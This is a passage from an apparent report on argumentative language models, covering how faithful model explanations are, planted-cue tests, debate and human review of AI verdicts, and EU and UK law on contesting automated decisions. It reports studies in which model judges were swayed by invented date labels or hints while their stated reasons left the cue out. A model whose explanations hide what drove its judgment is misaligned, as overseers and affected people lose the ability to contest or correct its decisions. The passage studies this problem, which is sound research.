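Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question, reasoning that an explanation that is incomplete but not false should sometimes include the missing factor. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 responses, while the chance for the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or was a mark beside an option, extra responses made little difference for any model. Incompleteness therefore accounts for part of the problem, mainly when the hint is a professor's opinion.

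Omissions are a bigger problem for contestation than for research, because a user can't dispute a factor that isn't in the explanation, whether the model left it out to save space or for some other reason. An argument graph with one supporter and one attacker is bound to be incomplete, so the important question is whether it includes the factors that decide the scores.

### Evidence about scoring

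Research on language models as judges comes closer to an ArgLLM's scoring step. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two responses and give a short reason. The researchers gave each response an invented label, such as "old (1950)" or "new (2025)", then swapped the labels. A judge that used only the content would make the same choice both times. The table shows the results for 100 pairs of creative-writing samples. The middle column measures how much more often a judge chose a response when it had the "new" label.

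| Judge | Shift towards the "new" response, in percentage points | Reasons that mentioned the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% |

On factual answers, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in about half of their reasons and still shifted by 37 and 32 points. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points and never mentioned the date. The models are old, and they chose between two texts instead of scoring one at a time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ArgLLMs. An ArgLLM's scoring prompt also has no such labels, but an argument's text can contain the same cues, such as "a 2025 study" or "experts". The judges in this test also had to give reasons, which an ArgLLM's scorer doesn't have to do.

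In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), models rated arguments for and against a policy, which earlier researchers had classed as strong or weak arguments. Only o3-mini and Mistral 4 Small partly reproduced the expected differences between the two sides on oil drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did on the DREAM Act, a US immigration bill. These results are evidence that scores can be wrong, but they don't prove a hidden bias, because the errors may be noise.

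### A test with a planted cue

An ArgLLM is well suited to a planted-cue experiment because it writes and scores arguments in separate prompts. For each of the 500 claims in StrategyClaim, researchers could write a sentence that favours the wrong answer, such as "A professor who studies this subject believes the claim is true" for a false claim. They could include the sentence in the writing prompt, the scoring prompt, both or neither.

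| | Scored without the cue | Scored with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Written without the cue** | Ordinary ArgLLM | Identical arguments, so the cue can act only on the scores |
| **Written with the cue** | The cue can act only through the arguments | The cue can act on both |

The claim's starting score should be 0.5, so that the model's own rating of it doesn't obscure the result. Each claim needs several runs to show how often the verdict changes by chance. At depth 1, a full set takes 12 prompts per claim (four to write arguments and eight to score them), so ten runs on 500 claims would take 60,000 short prompts. Adding a harmless sentence about the same professor, with no opinion on the claim, would show whether any extra text has an effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) used a similar placebo in a study of model judges, along with false labels and labels revealed only after the judgement.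 It found that planted labels changed the judges' explanations as well as their rankings.

The same model should also judge each claim both directly and with chain of thought, with and without the cue. This would show whether an ArgLLM is more or less easily misled than the methods it is meant to improve on.

To test whether readers could detect the cue's influence, the researchers would show some people graphs made with the cue and others graphs made without it. Each person would say whether something other than the evidence had influenced the result, then adjust any scores that seemed wrong. If people reported an influence equally often for both kinds of graph, they couldn't detect it. Their adjustments matter even more than these reports, because a user who restores the right verdict has corrected the system even without detecting the cue.

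The best result for the defenders would be for the cue to appear in the arguments, for example as "An expert in the field accepts this claim". A user could then judge how much the expert's opinion is worth and lower the score. If the scores changed but the cue did not appear in the arguments, the sceptics would be right about influences of this kind, and a user who disputed the arguments would be challenging text that had not caused the error.

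The cue might also have little effect on an ArgLLM even when it changes the model's direct answers. The model scores second-layer arguments without seeing the claim, so a cue attached to the claim can affect those scores only if a first-layer argument repeats it. A second layer might therefore weaken the cue's effect. Comparing how much the cue changes the scores in each layer would test this.

Researchers can plant a cue to test whether an ArgLLM can pass on a hidden influence, but this does not measure how much bias a model already has. They could use the brain tumour study for a first check of existing bias, because its 360 invented patients form 180 pairs who differ only in sex. With nine treatments, the adapted ArgLLM produced 1,620 pairs of graphs, so researchers could compare the arguments and scores for the man and the woman in each pair.

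## Whether people can use the arguments to catch mistakes

A user might notice that an argument is bad and correct the verdict, even if nobody can tell why the language model gave that argument a high score. Nobody appears to have published a test of how often ArgLLM users do this. Freedman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they planned human evaluations. In 2026, *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, the paper on ArgEval, left user studies to future work, and Dejl and colleagues presented ArgLLM-App without reporting a user study. The available evidence comes from similar tools and from experiments in which people read AI arguments but could not edit them.

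### Tools with editable arguments

Two systems similar to ArgLLM-App appeared in November 2026. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one that breaks documents into claims, evidence, rebuttals and the assumptions that connect them, and lets users rearrange all of these parts. The researchers demonstrated it to four professionals from their own networks (a data analyst, a business executive, an attorney and an immunologist) in video sessions of about an hour. The executive valued being able to judge a statement one part at a time and notice that "there's something that's wrong here". But the participants mostly watched and commented, and the researchers didn't plant errors or count how many the participants caught.

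The interviews are more useful as a record of what experts check. The attorney first asks which court a ruling came from and how recent it is. The immunologist gives little weight to papers without peer review and checks summaries against the original paper. An ordinary ArgLLM cites no sources, so neither expert could run their usual checks on its arguments. The data analyst said sorting through documents was also a way of learning to understand them. A user who starts from a finished graph skips that step and may be worse at criticising the result.

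*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) attaches an editable argument graph to each answer in a chat. In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept another request to review a paper, and the claim that they should accept starts at 40%. When the researcher raises the score of an argument about their capacity to do the review, from 0.60 to 0.90, the claim rises to 52%. After they submit the edit with a note, the language model redraws the graph and the claim reaches 63%. The question has no correct answer, so the example can't show whether the edit improved the decision. The language model may also keep its original graph if it justifies doing so, whereas an ArgLLM's formula always applies the edit. Nowak and colleagues have not yet studied whether the graphs help people detect errors inserted by researchers, but they plan to.

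### Explanations for one side or both

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran the experiment that most resembles reading a small argument graph. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge the truth of 20 claims each, half of them true, which other people had written to be hard to check. The researchers split the participants into five groups of 16 and gave four of the groups Wikipedia passages, explanations from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) or both. The explanations were either one-sided, with a verdict on the claim and the reasons for it, or two-sided, with an argument that the claim was true next to an argument that it was false.

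The table gives the participants' accuracy, depending on whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation for the claim reached the right answer.

| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| A one-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| A two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and a one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

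People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Overall, the one-sided group was right 74% of the time, slightly less often than ChatGPT (78%), so its oversight did not improve accuracy. Arguments for both sides removed the harm from wrong explanations but also about half of the benefit from right ones. The table implies an overall accuracy of about 69% for the two-sided group, compared with 73% for people who read the passages.

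The two-sided explanations are much like a depth-1 graph without scores or a verdict. They also fit evaluative AI, a design Tim Miller proposed in 2023. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) summarises it as giving people evidence for or against a decision instead of a single recommendation. The ArgEval researchers describe their system as in the spirit of this idea, although it gives a score for each option.

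Reading both sides isn't enough to catch a mistake, as one example shows. The claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for wins, when he ranks fifth. ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated the error, citing Wikipedia, and its opposing argument gave the correct rank. Both were fluent, and a reader without the source had no good way to choose between them. Participants who saw both sides were asked to explain their decisions, and 42% of the reasons they gave were that one side seemed stronger. Another 27% were that both sides gave the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong one. With a better model, readers would probably have that clue less often.

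Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested more kinds of help on a more realistic task in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers split people into ten groups of about 72 and varied how much of this each group saw. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where it was right only about 60% of the time.

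Unassisted participants judged about 69% of these sentences correctly. Only the search results with the quoted evidence raised accuracy significantly, to 73%. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict reached 84–86% on the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unassisted people on those it had misjudged. Another group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. These neither helped when the assistant was right nor hurt when it was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them.

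Showing a verdict with a confidence level, or with evidence and reasoning, produced significant over-reliance, while showing the verdict alone did not. An ArgLLM's standard screen resembles the versions that misled people because it shows the verdict with reasons and a numerical strength, though it also includes an opposing argument. A developer could hide the verdict until the user has rated the arguments. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less likely to rely on AI advice uncritically if they had to make their own decision first.

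They also cite research in which numerical confidence levels did not reliably help people decide when to trust an AI system. The evidence on graphs is more encouraging. Nowak and colleagues cite studies in which argument maps improved comprehension and critical thinking, but those studies don't establish that people can read a graph whose strengths come from a formula. In the cough example, a user could delete the argument about doctors and still get "false". A simple test would be to ask people to predict which edits would change the verdict before they make any.

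### Judging debates between models

AI safety researchers have proposed debate as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue, and a person or a weaker model judges. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues tested both in 2024 with debaters that could read a text hidden from the judge. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in this and similar experiments were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. In an earlier experiment with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

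*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) repeated the comparison with people who already had opinions. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims about the disease before and after a session with GPT-4o. The session was either a debate or a conversation with a consultant, and participants could ask questions in both. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant.

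| Session | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Consultant | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

People gave up fewer right answers with debate, but they did not correct a larger share of their wrong ones. This is some support for the ArgLLM's practice of arguing both sides, but losing 15% of right answers is a large loss when most answers are right. If ArgLLM users corrected wrong verdicts and overturned right ones at the same rates as people in the debates, GPT-4o's accuracy on MedClaim from a neutral start would stay at about 0.74, well below the 0.85 it reaches when asked directly. With an estimated claim score, its accuracy would fall from 0.83 to about 0.78. The participants were revising their own answers, not a machine's verdicts, so the real rates could be higher or lower.

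*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment. Its 507 participants judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers aimed for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a consultant.

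These gains are uncertain. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and below the 50% expected from guessing, so even if its members had guessed both times, their score would have risen on average. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 92 people, too few for a final score of 57.6% to be clearly better than chance.

Carro and colleagues also found two ways to get more accurate answers from human judges. Among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 85% confident afterwards gave only 28% of the answers but were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. When the researchers combined several people's answers by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. An organisation could therefore have several people contest the same graph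 separately and then compare their results, although ArgLLM-App currently supports only one user at a time.

None of these experiments tested contestation. The table compares them with what an ArgLLM-App user can do.

| Design | Arguments for both sides | Verdict from the system | Power to edit the reasons and see the verdict change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, one-sided | No | Yes | No |
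| Si and colleagues, two-sided | Yes | No | No |
| Jain and colleagues, opposing outputs | Yes | Two conflicting verdicts | No |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | Yes | No | No, but participants could question the debaters |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | Yes | No | No |
| ArgLLM-App | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Editing could help, because a person who has to choose an argument and score it may read it more carefully. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) mentions an encouraging experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which structured deliberation with an AI assistant made people's decisions on graduate admissions more accurate. But deliberating with an assistant is different from changing a score that determines the verdict.

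### Editing towards a belief

Editing also creates a risk that was absent from the reading experiments. An ArgLLM user who dislikes a conclusion can adjust the scores until the system produces the one they want, whereas a reader can only reject it. The user then has a graph that seems to confirm the belief they started with.

Researchers working on the method don't always treat this as a problem. Yin and colleagues open their paper on contestability with the premise that AI-driven decisions should align with human preferences. That makes sense for their film example, where the user's taste is the standard, but not for a factual claim.

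Evidence from the debates is mixed on how stubborn people are. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, sceptics gained as much accuracy from debate as people with mainstream views, about seven points each. People also gave up about half of their correct answers when a consultant argued against them, so being too easily persuaded may be as common a problem as stubbornness. But after a debate, people who had been unsure of a wrong answer corrected it 62% of the time, compared with 33% for people who had been very sure. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains for people who were less confident at first, though the difference could be due to chance. Confidence is relevant here because the people most likely to edit a graph are presumably those who feel sure that it is wrong.

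### The work of checking

Contesting a graph takes time, and people have little time for each decision. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, participants took 1.0 minute per claim with a one-sided explanation and 2.5 minutes with the Wikipedia passages. Each session in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes. If an ArgLLM user spent half a minute on each argument, a depth-2 graph with six arguments would take three minutes, and the largest graph in ArgLLM-App would take 36 minutes. ArgLLM-App and ArgEval use shallow graphs partly for this reason, but neither paper measured the load on users.

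Users will probably check a few arguments and trust the rest. The executive in the GroundWork interviews described spot-checking AI summaries, especially on familiar subjects, so errors on unfamiliar subjects are more likely to go unnoticed. Giving users more time may not help, since Si and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long people spent on a claim and whether they judged it correctly.

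Software could do some of the checking first. In Glassbox, several language models inspect each graph and send it back for repair if most of them reject it. In the demonstration, they caught a draft in which two supporting arguments had no link to the claim. This leaves users fewer structural faults to find, but Nowak and colleagues have not yet compared the models' judgements with people's.

### The missing trial

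To test whether people can contest verdicts effectively, researchers would need to use verdicts they already know to be right or wrong, and compare graphs that people can edit with graphs that they can only read. Five groups would cover the main alternatives.

| Group | What participants get |
|---|---|
| Passages | Retrieved passages about the claim, with no AI verdict |
| Fixed graph | The verdict, arguments and scores, with no way to change them |
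| Editable graph, delayed verdict | The same graph with sliders and new arguments, but the verdict updates only after they submit |
| Editable graph, live verdict | The same, with the verdict updating after every edit |
| Chat | The same model's verdict, which they can dispute in ordinary messages |

The passages group is included because passages have been hard to beat in earlier experiments. Comparing the fixed graph with the delayed one would show whether editing helps. Comparing the delayed graph with the live one would show whether people edit differently when they can see the verdict change as they work. If users of the live version tend to stop as soon as the verdict matches their first opinion, they are steering the verdict toward that opinion instead of checking it.

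Each participant would judge 20 claims, ten with a correct verdict and ten with an incorrect one, without knowing the proportions. They would record their own answer and confidence before seeing any help, and again at the end. Some incorrect verdicts should come from a visible fallacy, some from a sound-looking argument with an inflated score, and some from the model leaving out a decisive argument. Some of the correct verdicts should rest on a bad argument, to show how often a sound objection turns a correct verdict into an incorrect one.

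The main result would be the number of errors corrected and the number introduced in each group. In the groups with a graph or a chat, a participant corrects an error if the system was wrong and their final answer is right, and introduces one if the system was right and their final answer is wrong. For editable graphs, the researchers should also count changes in the system's verdict, since a person may reach the right answer without managing to edit the graph so that it produces that answer. Half of the verdicts in the trial are wrong, which is more than in normal use, so the researchers would have to weight the two counts by the system's real accuracy to estimate the net benefit.

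Such a trial is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in spoiled verdicts from 15% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 680 judgements of correct verdicts per group if the judgements were independent. But answers from the same person tend to be alike. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need about 1,300 judgements, or 130 people making ten judgements each. Five groups would take 650 people, not many more than Carro and colleagues recruited. A smaller version with doctors or lawyers would show whether expertise changes the result.

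The researchers should also bring the same people back for later sessions. When Jain and colleagues did this with their fact-checkers, unassisted participants' average accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The quoted evidence no longer helped participants on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with a verdict and confidence level, now made them less accurate than working alone.

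## What the law and organisations require of contestation

Unlike a volunteer who disputes an argument in an experiment, a person who loses a loan or a benefit needs someone with the power to change the decision and a duty to respond. Software can't create that duty, so it has to come from the law or the organisation's own rules.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions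 must contain its own suitable safeguards. Automated decisions about public benefits will usually depend on such a law, so a claimant's right to contest them comes mainly from national rules.

A ruling by the EU's highest court shows what people must be told about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain data about her equal weight. But the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, so the explanation could not account for the refusal.

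In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people subject to automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right is to let them contest the decision effectively. In the terms used for AI explanations, the court requires an explanation to be faithful, not merely plausible.

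The explanation must also be short and clear. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It suggested that a company might comply by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. Leofante and colleagues consider this kind of explanation, known as a counterfactual, too limited to support a real challenge. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

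An organisation using an ArgLLM therefore couldn't comply by sending out the DF-QuAD formula and a 73-node graph. It would come much closer to complying with a short account of which arguments decided the case and what would have reversed the verdict. It is less clear whether the organisation would also have to explain the argument scores. The scores are part of what it applied, but nobody can yet faithfully explain why a language model gave an argument 0.8. The court held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, which suggests that the organisation may have to explain the scores too.

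Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each one. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the same court limited this workaround by holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an ArgLLM's verdict if officials nearly always follow it.

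### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. ArgLLM-App's sliders would help with the last of these. But the overseers work for the organisation, so Article 14 gives the affected person no way to object.

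Article 86 does give that person a right to an explanation, but not a right to contest the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the person can ask the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers decisions that a human made on the basis of the system's output, which Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

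*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. It did not postpone Article 86, which on a plain reading has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk also start in December 2027, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 covers nothing until then.

Systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installed an ArgLLM in mid-2027 and did not significantly change its design could therefore put off these duties until then.

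In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, proposes that people first ask the deployer for an explanation and then, if the answer suggests a breach of the Act, complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. It also wants deployers who refuse to explain to give reasons within a fixed time. BEUC warns that the right to an explanation may become a formality without clear guidelines.

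Even with them, the authority would investigate a breach of the AI Act, not rehear the benefit claim. Several member states also had yet to appoint an authority to complain to, according to a summer 2026 report, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed the rules on automated decisions. *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced these articles, which let organisations automate most significant decisions but keep tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

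An organisation that does so must give people information about the decisions it makes about them and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest those decisions. These safeguards don't depend on a contract or consent, so they can cover a benefit claim directly. They apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

| Rule | Who can use it | What they must be told | Who must respond |
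|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A person subject to a significant, solely automated decision (Article 22(3) gives a right to contest only in contract and consent cases) | The procedure and principles actually applied | The organisation responsible for the decision, through a human if the person asks for one |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who oversee a high-risk system | The system's capabilities and limits | Nobody has to respond to the affected person |
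| AI Act, Article 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The deployer, with an explanation |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A person subject to a significant, solely automated decision | Information about the decision | The organisation, through a human if the person asks for one |

None of these provisions requires the reviewer to be independent of whoever made the first decision. They also don't set out how convincing an objection has to be, or what the organisation must do if the objection succeeds.

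### What contestation needs beyond an explanation

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed public responses to a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. The respondents disagreed about what contestability should involve, but they saw it as a protection for individuals and described it as similar to challenging a human decision. Bayamlioğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, likewise treats the right to contest as a matter of due process, and surveys administrative, procedural and technical ways to provide it.

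Henin and Le Métayer (2022) distinguish explanations, which describe how the system arrived at a refusal, from justifications, which show that the refusal is right by a standard outside the system, such as the rules of the benefit. Contesting the refusal means arguing that it fails such a standard. An argument graph can blur the distinction because its arguments read like justifications, but a score of 0.8 is a language model's rating of how compelling an argument is, not the weight the law gives it.

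Alfrink and colleagues (2023) turned earlier research into a design framework for contestable AI. Its software features include explanations and interactive control over decisions. Other features need an organisation to support them, including a channel for requesting human review and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. The framework also includes quality checks after launch and third-party oversight. An ArgLLM provides much of the explanation and control but very little of the rest.

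### A refused benefit claim

Suppose a benefits office uses an ArgLLM to judge the claim "This applicant is unable to work" for an applicant with a back injury. The claim starts with a score of 0.5. All scores in this example are invented.

| Argument | Link | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor's letter states that the applicant cannot stand for long | Supports the claim | 0.6 |
| Payroll data show that an employer paid the applicant in May | Attacks the claim | 0.8 |

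DF-QuAD gives the claim a final strength of 0.4, so the office refuses the benefit. The applicant reads the graph and sees at once that it is wrong about the payment in May, which was sick pay. If the refusal letter had given only "insufficient evidence of incapacity" as the reason, the applicant would not have seen this mistake and might have sent another doctor's letter instead of a payslip.

The objection enters the graph as an attack on the payroll argument, and its effect depends on its score.

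| Score of the sick-pay objection | Payroll argument | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.48 | Refused |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Refused |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.76 | Granted |

Whoever sets that score decides the case. If applicants can set it themselves, anyone can obtain the benefit by entering an objection and scoring it 1. If the language model sets it, the applicant is appealing to the system that made the mistake. If an official sets it, the applicant has a human reviewer, but the official can reject a sound objection by scoring it 0.2 while the screen shows that the system took it into account. The guarantee that a supporting edit never lowers the claim's strength holds in every row of the table, but it doesn't help the applicant in the first two rows.

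The applicant may also need help to object, so a benefits office would have to decide whether an adviser or a charity can open the graph, and whether they see the same version as the official.

A successful objection then requires a remedy. The office has to change the verdict from "refused" to "granted" and pay the benefit, probably with arrears. It should also look for other applicants whose sick pay the system mistook for wages, most of whom will not have complained. If the official still refuses, the applicant needs another way to challenge the decision. In the UK, a claimant can usually ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal. The tribunal isn't bound by the graph and can ask whether the office should have relied on payroll data at all.

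### A record of who changed what

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, from October 2026, describes one procedure built around an argument graph. Humza Akhtar of MongoDB, a database company, and Brian Freeman of Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling manufacturer, designed it for labelling industrial data. AI agents write scored arguments for each possible label and cite their sources. An employee in the named role of steward can accept, reject, modify or add arguments, and no label enters the catalogue until the steward has finished the review.

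In their demonstration on invented data, two agents label a temperature sensor in an air handler differently. One has only the sensor's name, which suggests discharge air. The other uses the manual, which places the sensor where air streams mix. The labels start with nearly equal margins, 0.045 for discharge air and 0.044 for mixed air. The steward rejects an argument based only on the sensor's abbreviated name, which raises the margin for mixed air to 0.821. The steward then adds an argument that cites the manual, which raises it to 1.758.

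The proposed record keeps the rejected argument and the scores before and after review. It also includes each action, with the steward's identity and reason, and the model and prompt that produced each argument. An auditor can recompute the result from the stored arguments without rerunning a language model.

For the benefit claim, such a record might show that the applicant submitted a payslip, that a named official scored the objection at 0.2 because the payslip had no date, and that the claim's score rose from 0.40 to 0.48. A tribunal could go straight to the missing date. Over many cases, a manager could see which officials give nearly every objection a low score.

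Because corrections can carry over to later cases, the design lets only verified decisions become precedents. If a reviewer withdraws a precedent, the system flags the decisions that relied on it. A benefits office could use these links between decisions to trace other people affected by the sick-pay mistake.

Other parts would transfer badly. The person who contests is the organisation's own expert, and in a second example, about a warranty claim, the same steward rejects one argument, adds another and authorises the result. That is reasonable for a faulty air handler, but a benefit claimant needs to be able to start the challenge and to have it reviewed by someone who did not make the original decision. The demonstration software also automatically gives a score of 0.85 to any argument the steward adds. If the benefits office copied this rule, every objection to the payroll argument would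 succeed, whether or not it was true.

Much of the design, including the check on precedents, has also not been built yet. The demonstration runs the full process on one sensor, and a second edit to an argument overwrites the first, even though the record is meant to be permanent. Akhtar and Freeman have not measured whether the process improves decisions or how much work it creates, and they point out that being able to reconstruct a decision doesn't make it correct.

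### Practicable review, or the look of it

Argument graphs have practical advantages in legal disputes. A visible argument can direct a person to the right evidence, as the sick-pay example shows. A graph also makes it easier to produce the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested, because software can recompute the verdict without the payroll argument and report the difference. An official who has to answer each objection separately will find it harder to send a standard reply.

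The same features could make a poor review look careful. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* warns that reviewers may approve AI proposals with a single click, which records that they agreed but not what they checked. Requiring a reason for each edit helps, but a hurried official can enter a stock phrase such as "evidence considered" every time. Displayed numbers can also mislead reviewers. In the sensor example, the software rescales the two margins for display and shows the near tie as 1.00 and 0.99, which a reviewer could mistake for high confidence in both labels.

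A graph also tends to limit the dispute to what it contains. The applicant can dispute the payment in May, but "unable to work" may be the wrong test for this benefit, and the applicant can't change the test with a slider. People may still come away satisfied. Leofante and colleagues cite user studies in which contestability affected how fair people considered an AI system, but feeling fairly treated does little for the applicant if the reviewer ignored the payslip.

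A detailed record could weaken a claimant's legal position. The rights to contest in the GDPR and the UK rules apply only to solely automated decisions, so an office could cite a log full of officials' edits as proof of meaningful human involvement and argue that those rights don't apply. But the edits might be trivial even if the log is accurate. A court would have to check whether the officials ever changed an outcome, and the log would help it do so.

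An organisation can run a similar check itself by giving the evidence from a sample of contested refusals to a second official, who sees neither the graph nor the first official's scores. If the second official would have granted many of the claims that the first refused, the reviews are weak, however complete their records are. Tribunal decisions provide another comparison, but only for claimants who appeal that far.
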